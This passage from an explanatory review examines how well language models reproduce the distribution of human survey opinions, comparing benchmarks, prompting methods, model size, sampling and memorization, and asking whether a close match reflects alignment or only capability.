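Meister and colleagues found that naming the group helped both people and models less with books than with politics. Book preferences seem harder to predict, but with so few ratings the benchmark would have had trouble showing any improvement. Pew's samples are much larger, so GPT-4's score of 0.181 on OpinionQA is almost entirely the model's own error.

### People guessing how other people answered

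To put the models' scores in context, Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the same distributions for OpinionQA and the books. Four workers estimated each distribution. The researchers left out GlobalOpinionQA because the task would have required detailed knowledge of many countries.

The workers' average TV was 0.250. GPT-4 scored 0.204 with written percentages, Opus 0.219, Llama 3 70B 0.225, Haiku 0.235 and GPT-3.5 0.259. A uniform guess would score about 0.302 on these two datasets, so the workers' error was about a sixth lower than a uniform guess's, and GPT-4's was about a third lower.

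Meister and colleagues don't consider this a demanding standard. People are known to misjudge the opinions of the opposing party, and nobody would accept a survey based on guesses about what others think. The comparison may also favor the models, because the 0.250 appears to be an average of individual workers' errors. Averaging the four estimates before measuring the error would give an equal or lower figure, since the workers' mistakes can partly cancel.

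### Naming the group and giving examples

A prompt that names a group can bring out a stereotype of it. When Meister and colleagues told five models to answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, and real Democrats said so 33% of the time. For "very likely", the figures were 25% and 12%. These are averages over 235 books, so the small number of ratings per book can't explain the difference. The models' answers apparently reflect a stereotype of Democrats as much keener readers than they are.

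Adding the group's real answers about five other books made the gap much smaller. Five example distributions also significantly reduced the overall error for people and for every model except GPT-3.5, though the models' scores in that comparison came from sequences of 30 answers. Pham and colleagues extend this idea with a system that looks up related World Values Survey questions and their answers. Combined with extra training, the system reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence by up to 44% on average relative to strong baselines.

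Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of prompt with written percentages for China and Germany. The table gives the Wasserstein alignment score, where higher is better.

| Model | China, not named | China, named | China, five examples | Germany, not named | Germany, named | Germany, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
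| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 |
| Average of eight models | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

For China, the examples raised GPT-4's score by 0.038 beyond what naming the country achieved, but raised GPT-5's by only 0.004. GPT-5 seems to have already had most of the information in the examples. For Germany, the examples slightly lowered both models' scores.

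Some of GPT-4's error had a cause other than missing knowledge, because translating the prompt into Chinese also raised its score, without adding any information about Chinese opinion. When the prompt named China but gave no example answers from the country, GPT-4 scored 0.825 in English and 0.872 in Chinese. The Chinese score was higher than its score in English with five examples.

### Groups that models represent less well

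Kambhatla and colleagues took the default percentages that models wrote when the prompt named no group, and compared them with the answers of many separate groups. The table gives the Wasserstein score as a percentage for four of their five models.

| Group | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.2 90B | Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 83.2 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| Northern America | 83.2 | 91.7 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
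| South America | 88.9 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Central Africa | 85.5 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Very liberal Americans | 87.8 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Moderate Americans | 92.3 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Very conservative Americans | 85.1 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.7 |

Llama, Mistral and Qwen were much closer to Western Europeans than to Central Africans, but Claude was slightly closer to Central Africans. Of the ideological groups, all four models scored lowest for very conservative Americans. The fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, scored only 38.0 for Central Africa and was furthest from very liberal Americans. Of the three income groups, every model scored lowest for middle-income respondents, though by only about two points on average.

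These differences are uncertain because each group's score comes from only four to six test examples. A low score also doesn't prove that a model knows little about a group, because groups with evenly spread opinions are easier to match and no default can fit every group.

Liu and colleagues compared default percentages with answers from 66 countries and regions on 144 questions and found a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although a Chinese company developed it, it scored only 0.817 for China. Most countries' answers were closer to the average across all countries than to DeepSeek-R1's answers.

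Prompts that name the country are a better test of what a model knows. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four models on 125 countries. For each country, the models estimated what share of their compatriots people think would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. All four were less accurate for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Each factor explained between 8% and 27% of the variation in error, so other causes accounted for much of it.

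In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how scores change when the same question is asked about a specific group instead of the general population. A score of 0 is as good as a uniform guess, and 100 is perfect. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups, 1.5 for age groups, and 1.2 for men and women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so they regard these drops as an upper bound.

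A model that ignored the group and always described the general population would produce a similar pattern. Its score would drop only a little for women, whose answers are usually close to the average, and much more for very religious people. The size of the drop therefore depends on both how distinctive a group is and how much the model knows about it.

### Model size and general ability

SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, personality tests, moral dilemmas and gambling choices. Its score compares the model's TV from the human answers with that of a uniform guess:

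$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV_{\text{model}}}{TV_{\text{uniform}}}\right)$$

For the group that splits 40/30/20/10, a model that always answers "a great deal" would score −200, because its TV of 0.60 is three times the uniform guess's 0.20. Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models to write percentages and took the base models' distributions from token probabilities.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger post-trained models generally did better.

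| Model | Base, token probabilities | Post-trained, written percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | – | 28.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. That trend fits the post-trained models much better than the base models. From 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose by about 40 points for Qwen's post-trained models but by less than 5 for its base models, and Llama's base models scored lower as they got larger. Even among post-trained models, Google's Gemma-3 stopped improving between 12 and 27 billion parameters.

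One explanation for the trend is that larger models encode more information about people, but it appears only when they write percentages. Another is that small models are bad at writing percentages. The second must account for some of the trend, because post-trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 21 points below its base model, and post-training is unlikely to have erased that much information about human behaviour.

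Other results show a weaker effect of model size. Kambhatla and colleagues found no clear pattern within model families, although larger models did well more consistently across datasets and methods. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) reports results on 20 questions from each of five surveys. The untrained Qwen3-32B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.94, worse than the 0.81 of Qwen3-4B. Using a small sample of real answers alone gave 0.135. The models' figures come from token probabilities, so overly concentrated answers could have hidden any advantage the larger model had in knowledge.

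To see which abilities go with good simulation, Hu and colleagues compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between replies | 0.71 |
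| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

The correlation with MMLU-Pro suggests that broad knowledge helps, but eight models are too few to establish much about the differences between benchmarks. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.69 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.94, and −0.34 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.48. Almost any ability that improves with model size would also correlate with the score.

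Extra reasoning hardly changed the results. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering. Step-by-step prompts lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. We would expect this if the models lacked information about the groups, since more reasoning doesn't supply it. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning makes the simulated people too rational.

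The newest models in SimBench date from April 2025, and the newest in the study by Liu and colleagues is GPT-5, from August 2025. If the trend among post-trained models has continued, the leading models of October 2026 should do better, but neither study tested them.

### Questions with consensus and questions that divide people

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions with different amounts of disagreement, measured by the normalized entropy of people's answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76/24. Above that, post-training lowered the score. The 40/30/20/10 group has an entropy of 0.92, so it falls in the range where the base models did better.

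Hu and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse during preference training. They estimate that post-training added 4.7 points overall, with lower entropy in the models' answers subtracting 1.7 and other effects, probably including better understanding of instructions, adding 6.5.

Neither the pattern nor the estimate isolates the effect of post-training, because the researchers changed both the model and how it expressed its answer. When they read token probabilities from the post-trained models as well, many of those models scored far below zero. The 6.5 points may therefore come largely from letting the post-trained models write percentages.

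The base models' advantage on divided questions may also come mostly from spreading their answers evenly. To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, Hu and colleagues divide each TV by the uniform guess's average TV over the whole dataset, so a uniform guess no longer scores 0 on every question. If that average were 0.335, as it is for SimBench's general-population questions overall, a uniform guess would score 40 on the 40/30/20/10 group and −115 on a group that splits 97/1/1/1. Any model with fairly even answers will therefore score well on divided questions and badly on questions where most people agree, regardless of how much information it has about the group.

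### Missing knowledge or lasting bias

If the remaining error is mainly missing knowledge, it should shrink as models become more capable. The results for post-trained models mostly fit this prediction, including GPT-5's higher scores for China and Germany when the prompt names the country. GPT-5 nearly tied with older models in the average over 66 countries, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because those prompts named no country, so GPT-5 could not apply country-specific knowledge.

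But even the top five models that Hu and colleagues tested often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulating others, belief in conspiracies and how funny people find a joke. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable and responsible prevents them from representing such views. This is plausible for manipulation and conspiracies, but it doesn't obviously explain the jokes. The models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes.

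A model can also misuse correct information. Powdthavee and Geiger first gave the models only a country's name, then added the true share of people there who were willing to give 1% of their income. This reduced the average error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 7.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but raised that of GPT-4o mini from 9.0 to 13.8 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13.0 to 14.9. People greatly underestimate how many others are willing to give, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied too heavily on the true share and so predicted much less underestimation than the survey found.

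On ordinary opinion questions, the written score seems to depend mainly on how well the model knows the group and how well it can turn that knowledge into percentages. Both tend to improve with capability. Stereotypes and a tendency to avoid certain views add errors that may remain in a more capable model. A correction based on real answers can remove some of these errors, as the five example distributions did for Democrats and books, without making the model more capable.

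### Remembered survey results

A model could also score well because its training data included the survey's results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) had GPT-4o mini write distributions for groups in the 2022 CES, an American election survey. The model's training data ran to October 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have included summaries of the results.

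Hu and colleagues argue that memorization probably has little effect on SimBench scores. Most of the benchmark's data comes in specialised files that web scrapers can't easily read, and a model would have to combine thousands of individual answers to get a group's percentages. Even on OpinionQA, the best models scored only about 60 out of 100. Scores also improved consistently with model size.

These arguments make it unlikely that the models remembered whole datasets, but they may have remembered parts. Pew publishes many of its results on ordinary web pages, with percentages for each party, so a model could have learned them without seeing the data files. A model could score 60 by remembering some results and guessing the rest. Larger models score better, but they also tend to remember more of their training text, so the improvement doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

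Powdthavee and Geiger tested directly whether models were recalling results, though on single percentages and not whole distributions. They gave the models a full description of each country, including its income level and people's own willingness to give, then swapped the countries' names. A model recalling results by country should have answered for the country named and become less accurate, but the average error of all four models changed by less than one percentage point.

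Powdthavee and Geiger also reversed the willingness figures, so that countries with high willingness appeared to have low willingness. Errors rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, which shows that these models used the figures. The researchers conclude that the models reasoned from the information provided, but the evidence is weakest for Claude, the most accurate model. Its error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

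The name swap also can't rule out that models use memorized survey results in ordinary opinion tests, where the prompt contains little except the group's name. In Powdthavee and Geiger's experiment, the full description included the best predictor of the answer, so the models could answer largely without memorized results. When Claude was given only the name and was off by 7.6 points, its estimate could have come from general knowledge of the country, memorized survey results or both.

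Questions about events after a model's training are a cleaner test. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which predicts votes in Germany's 2017 election, recommends using later elections for this reason. It takes its untrained models' errors as evidence against strong memorisation, but can't rule out that the models benefited somewhat from published results. For opinion surveys, the questions would need to be new as well. Many pollsters repeat the same questions for years and public opinion often changes slowly, so a model that remembered the 2022 results could still score well on a 2026 survey.

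## Whether a matching distribution shows alignment or only knowledge

"Alignment" usually means that a model acts as its developers and users intend, or according to values they would endorse. A model could match a group's opinion distribution closely without being aligned in this sense, and a well-behaved model could match it badly. The argument that the score mainly tests capability has three premises:

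1. To match a group named in the prompt, a model needs information about the group and a way of turning it into percentages or varied answers.
2. These are abilities, and they depend largely on the model's general capability.
3. A model can have these abilities whatever its values.

If the premises hold, a model's score shows whether it has all the abilities the task requires, but shows little about its values.

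The first premise is nearly true by definition, except when a model happens to match a group whose opinions are evenly spread. But it applies only to prompts that name a group. When a prompt doesn't, a model's answers can resemble those of Americans even if the model can't describe Americans, just as people in Ohio can hold typical Ohio opinions without knowing what their neighbours think.

The evidence for the second premise is good when models write out percentages, since SimBench scores rose with model size and MMLU-Pro results. Some SimBench questions have correct answers, so the model has to predict how many people will get them wrong, which takes knowledge of people but no particular values. The premise is weaker for sampling, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same "random" number in all 200 calls, while much smaller base models varied their answers. Sampling is still an ability, since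 training on mathematical distributions improves it, but it doesn't reliably come with general capability.

Meister and colleagues support the third premise by warning that people could use steerable models to spread misinformation or win users over to particular opinions. A campaign that wanted to mislead Republicans would benefit from a model that could predict exactly how Republicans were divided.

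### What users encounter

One reply is that users see a model's answers but not the reasons for them. A model that gives everyone the same answer to the Pew question fails to represent a divided public, whether the cause is ignorance, poor sampling or a fixed opinion.

This is right about the outcome, and the capability argument doesn't excuse that outcome. But even a model that samples perfectly gives only one view to someone who asks once, so the difference appears only across many users. It is also unclear whether the public's split is the right target. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that studies of models' opinions do not argue that the human distribution is "neutral". It adds that these studies mostly use multiple-choice questions, whereas users ask open-ended ones. Meister and colleagues also cite research in which models expressed different opinions in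 free text than in multiple-choice answers.

A single default answer may be harmless if the model changes it when it learns more about the user. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They consider a narrow default acceptable as a fallback and worry more about models that can't deviate from it.

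They also show that a developer could choose how often a model expresses each view. Their method adds a penalty to the usual reinforcement learning objective when the mix of views in the model's answers differs from a target mix, q. If p is the mix that ordinary training would produce, the best mix under the new objective is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

for each view s. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would produce a 99/1 split and the developer wants 60/40. With α = 0.5 the result is 92/8, and with α = 0.9 it is about 70/30. Within each view, the distribution of replies stays as ordinary training would have made it. In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 model, a practical version of the method moved the mix closer to its target.

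Two models with the same knowledge could therefore have very different defaults because their developers chose different targets, which counts against treating the default as a matter of capability alone. In the practical version, the target applies to the mix of answers across many prompts, so the model doesn't have to change its view each time someone repeats a question. Dierking and colleagues think this is closer to what matters in use. A test that repeats one question hundreds of times would miss this variety.

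### When the written percentages and the answers disagree

A model can accurately describe a group's spread of opinion in writing without following that distribution in its own answers. Liu and colleagues compared the top answer in each model's written percentages with the top answer in its log-probabilities. When the country was named, the two differed on 35% of World Values Survey questions for Qwen2.5-72B, 38% for Llama-3.1-70B and 40% for OLMo-3.1-32B, an average of 37%. On those questions, the written percentages could score well even though the model would never give their top answer at temperature zero.

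Poor sampling can't explain this by itself, because sharpening a distribution doesn't change its top answer. It also doesn't matter whether the model treats the survey prompt as asking for a random draw or its best guess, because the most likely answer should be the same. The model must therefore be using different estimates of the group for the two prompts, or something unrelated to the group, such as a preference for certain letters, must be affecting its answers to one of them. Neither estimate is clearly better, since the top answers were about equally accurate.

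The 37% may overstate the conflict, because a question on which the written percentages favour the other answer by 40 to 35 counts the same as one on which they favour it by 80 to 5. Written percentages tend to be flat, so near-ties are probably common.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise, which they call the balanced distribution. It is a weighted average:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{log-prob}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{written}}$$

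They choose the weight w by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L = TV(D, D_{\text{written}}) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \max_{k \ne t} D_k - D_t\right)$$

The first part keeps the mixture close to the written percentages. The second part adds a penalty whenever another answer k has a larger share of the mixture than t, the top answer by log-probability. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a question on how important family is, with log-probabilities of 21/65/10/4 and written percentages of 40/35/15/10. The log-probabilities are highest for the second option, while the written percentages are highest for the first. For these numbers, the first part of the loss is 0.30w and the second is λ(0.05 − 0.49w) until it reaches zero at w = 0.10. If λ is above 0.61, the best weight on the log-probabilities is about 0.10, which gives a mixture of roughly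 38/38/14/9. A small weight is enough here because the written percentages for the first two options were only five points apart. Liu and colleagues fit one weight to a whole dataset, and the log-probabilities received between 20% and 89% of the weight, depending on the model and dataset.

Averaged over six models and three datasets, the written percentages and the log-probabilities gave the same top answer on 71.6% of questions. For the mixture, agreement rose to 95.6%, but the total variation distance (TV) from the human answers also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%.

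The increase in agreement is largely built into the method, because the loss rewards it and a weight of 1 would produce 100%. In the original benchmark, which used the same three datasets with fewer countries, a uniform guess had a TV of 36.3%. By that figure, the mixture's five-point increase in error removes about two thirds of the written percentages' advantage over a uniform guess.

Liu and colleagues choose λ to maximise agreement minus TV, which counts a point of each equally. The mixture would score best unless a point of TV counted nearly five times as much as a point of agreement. But someone estimating a group's opinions has no reason to value agreement with the model's own top answer, and should use the written percentages. The model's answers are the right choice for finding out what users will read, since users never see the mixture.

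Liu and colleagues also checked their alignment scores against a test of everyday cultural knowledge in 11 countries and regions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, scores from the mixture followed the models' knowledge of each country more closely than scores from the written percentages did. Scores from the plain log-probabilities also followed it more closely than those from the written percentages in nine of the 12. Eleven countries and regions are too few for a firm conclusion, but this result doesn't fit the idea that written percentages show what a model knows and log-probabilities show only how it behaves.

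The mixture therefore doesn't establish whether the score measures alignment. The disagreement behind it is more informative, because it shows that a good written score is evidence about how a model describes a group and can't replace a test of the model's answers.

### Drawing the answers outside the model

If a model writes accurate percentages, ordinary software can draw answers from them. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models with a large knowledge-to-simulation gap, though they note that existing simulations of people did not work this way. Poor sampling would then be a flaw in the system's design, not in the model's values.

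Researchers who study sampling mostly accept that a model can use a tool to draw random numbers. According to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the usual practice is to have the model write code that calls a random-number library. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) agrees that such a tool gives unbiased samples efficiently, but studies unaided sampling because some settings provide no tool. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model that needs a program for one random number has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". This seems too strong, since statisticians also use software to draw random numbers. Even if the objection were right, it would apply to the model's understanding of probability, not its values.

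Some developers offer "decision models", which return a probability for each option. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that the analyst still has to turn each distribution into one answer per respondent. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested one of these models, TypeSafe's Jev, on two-option questions from Pew's panel.

On six questions, Jev's percentages for the whole population were off by 1.9 to 23.5 points. For example, it put ownership of retirement accounts at 70%, but the survey figure was 56%. Some errors for narrower groups were larger. Among men who said they had traditional values, 56% said that men and women have similar abilities at work, but Jev predicted 16%. An outside sampler drawing from Jev's percentages would reproduce these errors.

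Accurate percentages for each question would still not be enough to simulate whole respondents. If 50% of people have credit-card debt and 40% have a car loan, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 40%. Drawing the two answers independently would make it 20%, whatever the true share. A simulator can instead draw the first answer, give it to the model, and ask for the probabilities of the next. Wu and Xiao tried this on three sets of three questions. It made the match with real respondents worse in one set and hardly changed it in the other two, compared with predicting the second and third answers separately from the first.

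In two of the sets, swapping the order of the second and third questions produced a different simulated population each time. The order wouldn't matter if Jev's probabilities all described the same population. If two orders gave populations with a total variation distance of 0.10 between them, at least one would be at least 0.05 from the real population. These results come from selected questions and one version of one model, so other models may be more consistent.

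An outside sampler thus removes the error from the model's own sampling but not the model's mistakes about the group. For simulations, this supports the capability argument. For a chatbot, the question becomes one about the developer rather than the model. The developer could add a sampler but may have good reasons not to, since a user who asked twice might then get opposite opinions.

### One answer that covers several views

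When post-training makes a model's answers more alike, the lost variety may reappear within each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-trained models often combine several views in one long reply, where a base model would give one view at a time. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap*, the model becomes less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

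Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. They drew five replies per question and had GPT-4 classify each as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's replies were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both". The chat model's replies were about 11 times as long and more alike. They shared 36% of their distinct words on average, compared with 17% for the base model's replies.

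Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model reply was and how much of its content the chat model's reply covered. The base-model replies with the most content missing from the chat model's reply tended to be unhelpful, so they conclude that most of the lost variety had little value.

A multiple-choice survey doesn't measure whether a model presents several views within one answer. A model may explain all four positions on company data when a user asks an open question, but the survey requires it to pick one letter, and it may pick the same letter every time. It would then score the same as a collapsed model, even though every user who asked the open question had read all four views.

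But the evidence is limited. The open models had at most 7 billion parameters, all the questions were in English, and the researchers left out opinion questions related to identity, which are central to OpinionQA. They also compared the chat model only with what the base model produced, so a view missing from both wouldn't count as lost. Five draws could easily miss a minority view. One that appeared in 10% of the base model's replies would be missing from all five draws 59% of the time. The temperature of 0.5 would have made rare views even rarer.

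Not every kind of post-training leads to balanced replies. Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of a value using only multiple-choice questions, and the models increasingly took that side in free text too. Llama 2's "both" answers are therefore better evidence about how its developer trained it than about post-training in general.

An answer that covers several views also needs a different test. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people held four positions on company data, and a reply described three of them plus one that nobody held, it would score 75% on both. Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view, so a reply that gave equal space to a view held by 90% of people and one held by 10% could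 score perfectly on both and still mislead the reader about public opinion.

### With and without an assigned group

The capability argument is strongest when the prompt assigns a group, because a mismatch is then a failure at the assigned task. Even so, the failure may come from unwillingness. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models sometimes recognised which response fitted the requested perspective but didn't give it, though in most failures they couldn't recognise it either.

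When a model is not assigned a group to represent, it does not fail a task by differing from the American public. The difference may show a disposition to favour certain views, and the capability argument does little to explain which views those are. The direction of the difference is more informative than its size, because post-training can turn a slight lean into a 99% majority.

Steered performance can also change a great deal while the default barely changes. Dierking and colleagues restored their Llama models' ability to follow both perspectives, from near 0% to over 90% of new questions, but the models' default answers largely stayed on the side they had first been trained to take. A steered score is therefore a poor guide to a model's default opinions.

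### Telling four models apart

The four models in the table are hypothetical, and their scores come from the TV formula, not from experiments. The group splits 40/30/20/10 over the Pew options. Two models have learned this split, and the other two have learned 10/50/30/10 instead. The good samplers draw answers in the proportions they have learned or been given, while the bad samplers always give the most common answer. All four can arrange a list of 30 answers in the right proportions, as GPT-4o roughly could with 20. The last two columns assume 500 draws, and lower scores are better.

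| Model | Written percentages | 30-answer sequence | Log-probabilities | Repeated draws | Repeated draws, true percentages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the group, samples well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Knows the group, samples badly | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Does not know the group, samples well | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Does not know the group, samples badly | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

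When models are scored by log-probabilities or repeated draws, the model that is mistaken about the population but samples well ranks above the model that is informed but samples badly. When they are scored by written percentages or the sequence, the informed models rank first, but the scores can't show which models sample well.

Two measurements are enough to distinguish all four models. The percentages a model writes show whether it knows the group's opinions, and the answers it draws when the prompt gives the true percentages show whether it can sample. If outside software drew the answers from each model's written percentages, the score would be about 0.03 for both informed models and 0.30 for both mistaken ones. These scores would show how useful each model could be in a simulation.

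Real models can fail in ways that the table leaves out. A model that can sample but treats an ordinary survey prompt as a request for its best guess would score 0 with written percentages, 0.03 with the true percentages in the prompt, and 0.60 with ordinary repeated draws. An explicit request for a random draw should lower the last score. A model might also know that a group holds an offensive view but write a low percentage for it anyway. To detect this, an evaluator could test whether the model can pick out the group's real distribution when shown two.

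All of these tests assign the model a group or a target, so none of them shows which views it favours by default. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask the question without naming a group, shuffle the options to remove any preference for where an option appears in the list, and ask again as an open question. Support for the same view each time would be much better evidence of a disposition than the model's distance from the public's percentages.
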